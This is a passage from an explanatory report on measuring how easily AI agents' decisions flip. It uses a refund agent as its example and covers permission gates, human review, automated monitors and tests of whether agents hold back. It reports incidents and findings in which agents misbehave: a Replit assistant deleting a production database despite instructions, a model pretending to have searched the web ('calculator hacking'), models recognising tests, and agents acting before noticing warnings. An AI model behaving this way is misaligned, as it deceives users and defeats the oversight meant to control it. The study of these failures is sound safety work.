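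The high AUROC on ALFWorld may not carry over to refunds. Failed tasks there took 46 to 48 steps on average, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15 to 23. An agent that runs out of steps is easy to spot without repeated runs, but a wrong refund looks like any other payment. WebShop is a closer comparison, because an agent goes through much the same steps to buy the wrong product as the right one. All the measures did poorly there, and agents behaved very consistently on some tasks that they failed every time.

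Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and on general tool-use tasks. They used five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, and compared one main run of each task with three others. For one measure, a language model judged whether two runs had reached the same outcome. As a predictor of failure, this measure had an AUROC that ranged from 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11 percent of the telecom tasks, so its runs mostly agreed because they all failed. A company that reviewed only the telecom cases where those runs disagreed would have done worse at finding failures than one that picked cases at random. Both extremes are uncertain, since the airline figure rests on 13 failures and the telecom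 figure on 12 successes.

Bouchard and Chauhan also held the airline conversations fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.59. Whole runs therefore seem to predict task failure better than restarts at a single decision point. Token probabilities were even less dependable, predicting failure worse than chance in 91 of 240 combinations of score, model and task set. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend checking any such score in each deployment before relying on it.

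### What an AUROC of 0.70 is worth

Suppose a company's refund agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are failures. A detector flags 60 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 20 percent of the successes. For a detector that only flags or doesn't flag, the AUROC is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Here the AUROC is (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70, which is typical of the studies above.

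| | Failures | Successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,960 | 2,080 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 7,840 | 7,920 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Flagged decisions fail nearly six times as often as the others, so the flag is informative. But only 5.8 percent of flagged decisions fail, so most flags are false alarms.

Suppose every failure is a wrong payment that loses $200. Sending all the flagged decisions to the $20 reviewer would cost $41,600 and save $24,000, a net loss of $17,600. By the asking rule, a review pays for itself only if the chance of an error is above 20/200, or 10 percent. For flagged decisions to reach that error rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20 to 11 percent while still catching the same share of failures. The current detector would be worth using if each error cost more than about $347.

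The low failure rate causes the problem. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were failures, the same detector would flag 2,800 decisions, and 43 percent would be failures. Benchmarks are often closer to this case. Mehta's four agents got between 18 and 28 percent of the answers wrong, and Gemini got 72 percent of its flagged questions wrong. A company whose agent fails 2 percent of the time can't expect a similar percentage, even with the same AUROC.

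This calculation also leaves out the cost of the extra runs. Running each decision ten times would take 100,000 runs, and all but one run per claim would need simulated tools so that the agent didn't pay the same claim ten times.

### From one set of tasks to another

A company would save a lot of testing if an agent's scores on a public benchmark predicted how it would behave on refunds. Rabanser and colleagues give each agent a reliability profile made up of twelve metrics:

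| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in success or failure, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrased requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
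| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are |

Predictability was measured by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. In recent models, stated confidence matches the average success rate much better than in earlier ones. Recent models are also better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models are worse at it than earlier ones. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence matches its average perfectly, but its confidence is useless for choosing which decisions to check.

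In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the AUROC of the 15 agents' stated confidence ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 17 percent of the time, scores 0.80 for the consistency of its outcomes, close to the 0.81 to 0.87 of the four most accurate agents. An agent that succeeds about half the time has the lowest consistency score, 0.55.

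Agents with a higher overall reliability score tend to be more accurate. But a third of that score measures how closely the agent's stated confidence matched its actual successes and failures, so the score is partly calculated from the outcomes it would be predicting.

Flaws in the benchmarks can distort these comparisons too. The Princeton team found that agents could find some GAIA answers in a task file or in online copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies the right answer is both accurate and consistent, so such leaks could exaggerate the link between accuracy and consistency. In the customer-service benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors, such as wrong answer keys. With those tasks removed, most agents' confidence matched their success more closely, because a wrong key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. The team has fixed the leaks it found and now uses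 only the other 26 airline tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton warn that an agent can be reliable on one type of task and struggle on another. They report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, despite small gains in customer service. But they did not test whether an agent's reliability profile on one benchmark predicts its failures on the other. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and a different scaffold might change the profile.

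Other results suggest that such predictions need checking. The most damaging kind of faulty information differed between AgentPerturb's two benchmarks. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that checks agents for deliberately injected faults. After calibration on Qwen2.5 7B, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.53 on Llama 3.1 8B with matched tasks, tools and faults, and raised false alarms in 75 percent of healthy cases. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUROC to 0.89. The monitor detects faults rather than flips, but a company that changes its refund agent's model should probably recalibrate any flip-rate threshold too.

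### Evidence from real use

No study seems to have compared an agent's flip rate before release with its failures afterwards. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that benchmarks should rank agents by predictive validity, which is how well a ranking on one set of tasks matches the ranking on new ones. They propose three tests, using a benchmark for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment:

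- Rank the agents on some of the tasks and compare with their ranking on the rest.
- Rank them on five of the benchmark's six subject areas and compare with the sixth.
- Rank them on the original requests and compare with versions that have new wording, renamed machines, shifted dates or irrelevant details.

They would count rankings as unstable if the correlation was below 0.85 in at least two of the tests. They would begin with a pilot, and weaken their claim if the correlation on held-out tasks exceeded 0.95 for all three agent designs. They have not run the pilot or the tests. Their evidence so far includes a competition that scored entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution track (95 percent interval −0.64 to +0.45).

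The test with reworded requests comes closest to measuring flips. It would show whether the best agents still rank highest when requests are reworded, but not whether the agents that flip most also fail most in use. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to real outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent.

OpenAI has compared pre-release tests with real traffic, though it measured misbehaviour rather than fragility. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they measured how often the same kinds of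 misbehaviour occurred in its real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI also has a standard set of difficult prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Where both methods applied, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent. This is evidence that a random sample of real cases gives better estimates of failure rates than cases chosen to cause trouble, which many fragility tests use.

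The replays predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment didn't match the real one, while changes in what users asked for mattered less. This mismatch is a concern for agents because their decisions depend heavily on what their tools return.

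Williams and colleagues simulated tools for coding agents with some success. They had a language model produce the tools' outputs, given the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. Another model distinguished real runs from simulated ones no better than chance.

Models may also behave differently in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Flip rates from replayed refund claims should therefore be more realistic than those from invented claims.

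### Near-ties and confident mistakes

Rabanser and colleagues mention three failures in real use. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without user confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. The descriptions are too brief to show whether the decisions were fragile. From the same starting point, Replit's assistant might delete the database in one run out of a hundred, or in nearly every run.

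To find out, an investigator would need the full prompt and tool outputs up to the decision, along with the model version and settings. They could then rerun the decision many times on a copy of the system. If the agent deleted the database in 1 of 100 runs, the incident was a rare outcome, and more runs before release might have revealed the risk. If it deleted the database in 95 of them, and small changes in wording made no difference, the deletion was a consistent error that no flip test would have caught.

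Some test logs are detailed enough to identify confident mistakes. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.2 that had to find young cats in Seattle on a website. The location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent added "Seattle, WA" to it instead of replacing it, submitted the result without checking, and then repeated the mistake until the run ended. Each typing action was well formed, so the agent remained confident, and a monitor based on its confidence never raised an alarm, although one that tracked its actions did.

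Comparing different models doesn't always help either. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of the eleven models tested noticed that the evidence they were given was spatially impossible. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that doesn't check locations, then reported that the records were in order. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a defect in how a system's parts fitted together, which occurred in every run. A check of the system's structure found the defect, but a check for variation between runs would have missed it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common confident mistakes are.

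### A study that would test the link

To find out whether fragility predicts failures in use, a company could compare fragility scores with the outcomes of real decisions. For the refund agent, the study might go as follows:

1. The company draws a random sample of real claims and saves everything the agent saw when it decided, together with its decision.
2. Before anyone knows which decisions were wrong, testers write the variations and fix the rule for flagging a claim as fragile.
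3. They rerun each claim with simulated tools, for example 20 times as written and 20 times with meaning-preserving variations.
4. A reviewer who doesn't know the fragility scores decides every claim in the sample, and the company follows the reviewer's decision.
5. Analysts count how many of the agent's wrong decisions the rule flagged, how many false alarms it raised, and how much money reviewing only the flagged claims would have saved.

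The reviewer has to review every claim. If the company reviewed only the flagged ones, it would miss any errors in the rest, and the rule would appear to catch nearly every error.

The study also needs enough failures. At a failure rate of 2 percent, 1,000 claims contain about 20. If the rule flagged 12 of them, the 95 percent interval for its catch rate would be about 39 to 81 percent. With 10,000 claims, 200 failures and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent, but the reviews alone would cost $200,000. The testers could cut the number of runs from 400,000 to 48,000 by testing all 200 failures and a random 1,000 of the successes, without knowing which were which. The analysis would then have to count each sampled success 9.8 times to represent all 9,800 successes.

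The analysts should compare the fragility scores with warning signs that are easier to measure, such as the size of the claim, missing documents and the agent's stated confidence. Fragility is worth measuring only if it predicts failures that these signs miss. The analysts should also score disagreement between identical runs separately from flips under rewording, since nobody knows which better predicts failure for refunds. The share of failures with neither disagreement nor flips is the share that any test of this kind would miss, because the agent made the same error every time.

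To test whether the results carry over, the company could set the flagging threshold using claims from the first few months, then apply it unchanged to later claims, to another kind of request such as cancellations, and to the same agent after its model changes.

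## Using fragility to decide what an agent may do alone

A company deciding which actions its refund agent may take without a person's approval can start by asking how easily each type of decision flips and how much harm an error would do.

| | Choice rarely flips | Choice often flips |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs little | Act | Act and log |
| An error costs a lot | Get an independent check before acting | Gather information or escalate |

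The agent can look up an order or choose between two apology templates on its own, even if its choice of template changes with every rewording. The company should log the template choices, however, because small errors add up when they all go the same way. If the decision on a $2,000 refund depends on how the customer phrases the complaint, the agent should escalate or, as in Dong and colleagues' procedure, ask a question whose answer is useful enough to justify asking. A refund decision that never flips still needs a check, because the agent may be making the same error every time.

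This rule combines decision analysis with tests of language models, and nobody seems to have tried it on a working agent.

### Where cheap ends and costly begins

By the asking rule, a review pays when an error costs more than the price of the review divided by the chance of an error. Take the earlier example of a detector for an agent that fails on 2 percent of its decisions. Of the decisions it flagged as fragile, 5.8 percent were failures, compared with 1.0 percent of the rest. With a $20 reviewer who is always right, this gives three bands:

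| Cost of an error | Fragile decision | Stable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $350 | Act and log | Act |
| About $350 to $1,980 | Review | Act |
| Above about $1,980 | Review | Review |

Fragility changes what the company should do only in the middle band, whose range depends on how often the agent fails. At a failure rate of 20 percent, the same detector would give a band of about $47 to $180.

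*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a more general form of the asking rule that allows for delays and imperfect reviewers. It also warns against sending a case to a person merely because several agents disagree about it. The three bands are consistent with this warning because a flip counts only as evidence about the chance of an error.

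Ao and colleagues also prove that rereading the same evidence can't improve on the best decision the evidence allows, but new evidence can. In one of their experiments, GPT-4.1-mini answered four-option questions about a made-up body of knowledge. It got 24.3 percent right without a lookup tool, about the same as guessing, and 82.7 percent with one. On ordinary exam questions, though, giving the model Wikipedia lowered its accuracy from 90.7 to 87.2 percent.

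The proof compares workflows with an ideal decision-maker who makes full use of the evidence. Real agents misread things, so a second model can still catch some mistakes by reading the same file. But if the delivery record is false, a second model will probably make the same error as the first, so asking the courier is a more independent check.

### Setting permissions by type of decision

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. At the loosest, people observe and may audit the actions afterwards.

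A company can assign these levels to types of decision rather than to the agent as a whole:

1. It lists the types of decision the agent makes and separates them by what an error would cost and whether anyone could undo it. A $30 refund and a $2,000 refund are different types.
2. It starts every costly type at a strict level. Reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's choice, which gives an error rate.
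3. Testers measure flips on the same cases, using both meaning-preserving variations and changes that should alter the decision.
4. The company lets the agent act alone on a type only if it can be confident that the error rate is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.
5. Engineers enforce the limit in the software that runs the tools. An instruction in the prompt is weaker, because the agent's response to it may also flip.
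6. The company loosens the limits gradually and keeps sending a random sample of cases to reviewers.
7. After any change of model, prompt or tools, the type returns to its stricter level until it passes the tests again.

The fourth step quickly gets harder as errors become more expensive. If an error costs $200, the error rate must be below 10 percent, and 29 correct decisions out of 29 are enough to show this with 95 percent confidence. If an error costs $2,000, the limit is 1 percent and the company needs 299 correct decisions out of 299. At $20,000, it needs 2,995 out of 2,995, and the reviews alone would cost about $60,000. Repeated runs of one case don't count towards these totals, because an agent can make the same error in all of them. For rare and very costly decisions, keeping the check is usually cheaper than proving that the agent doesn't need it.

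Both guidance and evidence support the seventh step. IMDA's framework recommends managing changes carefully because small ones can have outsized effects. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a 38-point difference between the implicit thresholds of two GPT-5 models. In *AgentAbstain*, newer Claude and Gemini models were better than their predecessors at holding back when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. A company that tested only task completion would have missed that decline.

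Official guidance supports this approach. IMDA's framework recommends testing agents for accuracy, policy compliance and tool use before deployment, then rolling them out gradually, with human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports similar advice from a group of cybersecurity agencies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) asks government bodies to test agents against defined metrics and in adversarial scenarios. No official guidance seems to tie specific permissions to flip rates, so companies have to set limits based on their own costs.

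*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organisations let agents act without human approval, but only 49 percent can audit every action. Organisations that can't do so can't fully apply "act and log". *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56 percent of surveyed firms that use autonomous agents let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone or planned to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

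### Four kinds of gate

A gate is a check that determines whether an action goes ahead. The simplest is a fixed confidence cutoff, such as 95 percent for every decision. A cost-based threshold sets the cutoff by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of asking, as described earlier. An agreement gate runs the agent several times and allows the action only if the runs agree. A learned stopping rule stops the agent when a trained predictor indicates that the agent is likely to fail.

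The first three can be compared on the base-case claim, with the agent's earlier confidence of 0.93 and its earlier probabilities of paying (0.85), asking (0.12) and refusing (0.03). These are the average costs per claim, leaving out computing:

| Gate | If the true chance of validity is 0.93 | If it is really 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single run decides) | $22.70 | $30.70 |
| Fixed cutoff of 95 percent | $20.00 | $20.00 |
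| Cost-based threshold of 90 percent | $14.00 | $24.00 |
| Three runs must agree, otherwise ask | $16.30 | $22.50 |

The cost-based threshold works best when the agent's confidence is accurate. When the agent is overconfident, the fixed cutoff works best, but only because 95 percent happens to be high enough to send this claim to the reviewer. On a $2,000 refund, the same cutoff would let the agent pay at 96 percent confidence, with an average loss of $80, even though a review costs $20.

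The agreement gate saves money by blocking the rare refusals, which cost $279 each on average. It also sends 39 percent of these claims to the reviewer, although paying them would be cheaper in the first column. These referrals happen because the agent wavers, which is little indication of whether the claim is valid. A company could combine the two gates by using the cost-based threshold to choose the action and requiring a second run to agree before any refusal.

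*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer agreement to token probabilities. Token probabilities reflect how well the model predicts the next token, rather than whether its answer makes sense or is true, and reading them requires access to the model's internals. But measuring agreement requires extra runs, and Mehta's experiments showed that it misses errors that repeat across runs.

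*Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a learned rule for when a model should stop working on a problem. At each step of the model's reasoning, a small predictor reads its internal state and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the model stops and can hand the problem to a person or a stronger system. Models were more accurate on the problems they answered with this rule than with existing methods, but the tests covered mathematical reasoning rather than agents. For a refund agent, someone would have to train the predictor on past claims with known outcomes, and probably retrain it for each new model.

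### When a stronger model is worth paying for

Escalating to a stronger model is often much cheaper than escalating to a person. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its confidence is low. The experiments covered eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five sets of general-knowledge, mathematics and programming questions. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

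Escalation helps only when the cheap model is wrong and the stronger one is right. Bouchard derives a formula for how much better it is to escalate the least confident answers than to escalate the same number at random. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all possible escalation rates, is

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the cheap model and the stronger model. AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence predicts whether its own answer is right, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence predicts whether the stronger model's answer is right.

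Suppose the cheap model is right 70 percent of the time and the stronger one 85 percent, and AUROC₁ is 0.75. If the cheap model's confidence doesn't predict whether the stronger model is right, AUROC₂ is 0.50 and the gain is 5.25 points. If low confidence mostly marks questions that are hard for both models, the company would pay for the stronger model on many questions that it also gets wrong. AUROC₂ might then be 0.70, and the gain would drop to 2.7 points.

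Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores. When a score had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's own errors, a third model improved accuracy on four of the five question sets. The improvement disappeared, even at the same AUROC, when the score mostly reflected difficulty that the models shared. The real scores in the best two-model cascades had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

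In an earlier version, presented at ICML 2026, Bouchard found that a router, which chooses a model before any model answers, beat the best cascade on four of the five sets. A cascade always incurs the cost of the cheap model's answer, even if it then discards that answer. The revised version leaves this result out of its main text, so the result is weaker evidence than the rest.

These experiments used questions with known answers, and wrong answers did no damage. For refunds, the company should use past claims to measure how often the stronger model corrects the agent's errors and how often it overturns correct decisions. One extra model is probably enough. If that model's decision is also uncertain, the money is better spent on gathering new evidence or having a person review the claim.

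### Whether agents hold back in time

A company might not need gates if its agent knew when to stop. *AgentAbstain* tested whether 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

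The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. On average, the models succeeded on 81 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59 percent of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when an action would change something, refusing in 63 percent of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file and in 62 percent of tasks that asked only for information.

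Some agents acted first and noticed the problem later. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. Each model attempted each task only once, so these results can't separate flips from consistent errors.

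*AgentAbstain* also describes a related study, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), which adapts existing tests of online shopping, computer terminals and unanswerable questions. Some tasks become impossible because the instruction is vague or rests on a false premise, others because something in the environment is missing. Luo and colleagues measure whether agents stop and how quickly, which matters for refunds because an agent needs to stop before it pays.

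Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, argue that scoring agents only on completed tasks creates a bias towards proceeding. They propose a checkpoint before each tool call that blocks the call if the request is unclear, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks the authority. The agent must then ask for clarification, verify the fact or hand the case over. The results of *AgentAbstain* support putting such a checkpoint outside the agent, directly in front of the payment tool.

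### How people approve and interrupt agents

The best data on how people supervise agents come from the agents' developers and mostly concern programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

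The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 11 percent of stops were to request approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In a separate sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and could see only part of each customer's system. If its classifications are roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action without interrupting people often.

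Frequent approval requests are a poor safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of requests to run individual actions. To test how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

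Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people approve by habit.

A tired reviewer changes the asking rule. If the reviewer catches only a share c of errors and never blocks a right action, a review is worthwhile when

A < c × (1 − p) × E.

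In the base case, the chance of an error is 7 percent and an error costs $200, so a perfect reviewer prevents $14 of losses per claim. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors prevents $1.90 and costs $20. At that catch rate, a review would be worth its cost only if an error cost more than about $2,100. A company should therefore measure the catch rate, c, by adding known errors to the review queue, rather than assume it is 1. IMDA's framework recommends regular audits of human oversight, and suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take.

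Asking fewer, larger questions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than scrutiny, but they suggest that people read the plans.

OpenAI also uses a model to screen requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little harm. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3, so people had to look at 3 actions instead of 720.

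In tests with made-up cases, the reviewing agent stopped 90.3 percent of harmful actions by an overeager agent. Trębacz and colleagues stress that the reviewer offers no guarantees. Testers found ways to mislead it, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. A refund company could use the same arrangement by letting its agent handle drafts and lookups freely and sending only payments, refusals and account changes for review.

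### Several close decisions in one task

Permissions for single decisions can be too generous for whole tasks. Suppose the refund agent has to judge whether a claim falls under the returns policy, whether a photo shows real damage, and whether to pay. If all three are nearly tied and each has a 15 percent chance of flipping, the chance that at least one flips is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39.

With ten such decisions, the chance would be 80 percent. To keep it below 5 percent over three decisions, each would have to flip less than 1.7 percent of the time.

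This assumes that the flips are independent. If the same phrase in the complaint affects all three judgments, they may flip together, and the chance that at least one flips could be as low as 15 percent. If they never flip together, the chance is 45 percent. Some flips also don't change the outcome. For example, the agent may misread the photo but still send the claim to the reviewer.

The cost of the flips matters more than their number. If each flip wastes $6, three decisions with a 15 percent chance of flipping waste $2.70 per task on average, whether or not the flips are independent. If each flip wastes $265, the average is about $119. It therefore makes sense to require one careful approval just before the payment, after all the judgments that lead to it, instead of three approvals that people give by habit.

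Passing work between agents can do more damage than this arithmetic suggests. Ao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on 200 exam questions, both as a single agent and as a relay of several agents. Accuracy fell from 90.7 percent with one agent to 41.2 percent with two and 22.5 percent with five, which is no better than guessing. If each of the five agents had independently kept the right answer 90.7 percent of the time, accuracy would have been about 61 percent. Ao and colleagues attribute such losses to agents acting on a message instead of the original evidence. A reviewer at the gate should therefore see the customer's photo and order history, not just the agent's summary of them.

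### Objections to gating by fragility

Any gate creates a new boundary. If the agent may pay at 0.90 confidence but must ask at 0.89, a small change in wording can decide whether a person sees the claim. For honest claims near a well-chosen threshold, this does little harm, as the flat maximum implies. But fraudsters can learn the limit. If the agent pays refunds below $200 without asking, they may send many claims for $199. Random checks below the limit and a cap on each customer's total would make this less profitable.

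The permission can also flip from one test to the next. Suppose a company lets the agent act alone on a type of decision if no more than 10 percent of 50 test cases flip. An agent with a true flip rate of 8 percent would fail about 21 percent of tests by chance. One remedy is to set a higher limit for withdrawing permission than for granting it. If the company withdrew permission only when more than 15 percent of cases flipped, the same agent would lose it in about 4 percent of retests.

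A more serious objection is that a flip rate makes a bad target. The easiest way to lower it is to make the agent less responsive to everything, including the facts. Training an agent to keep its decision under thousands of rewordings might also teach it to overlook the sentence where the customer admits that the parcel arrived.

Scoring in pairs, as *AgentAbstain* does, guards against this. For refunds, the agent would pass only if it kept its decision after a rewording and changed it after a relevant fact changed. Both halves are needed because progress on one doesn't bring progress on the other. In *AgentAbstain*, a model that completed the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second. Developers should also train on the correct response to each case, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did with their worked cost calculations. Testers should write new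 pairs that the developers haven't seen.

Finally, this testing takes many runs. Testing fifty claims in two versions, with 20 runs of each, takes 2,000 runs for one type of decision. At 5 cents a run, that costs $100, the same as five reviews at $20 each. For an agent that works for an hour on each task and costs $2 a run, it costs $4,000. The company has to pay again whenever the model changes. Finding out which decisions were right can cost even more, since 299 reviews cost almost $6,000.

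The company can save most of this money by testing only decisions where the result could change whether the agent may act alone. If an error costs $30, the agent in the first example may act alone whatever its flip rate, and if an error costs $20,000, a person should check the decision anyway. Flip tests are most useful for decisions between these extremes, especially the most common ones.
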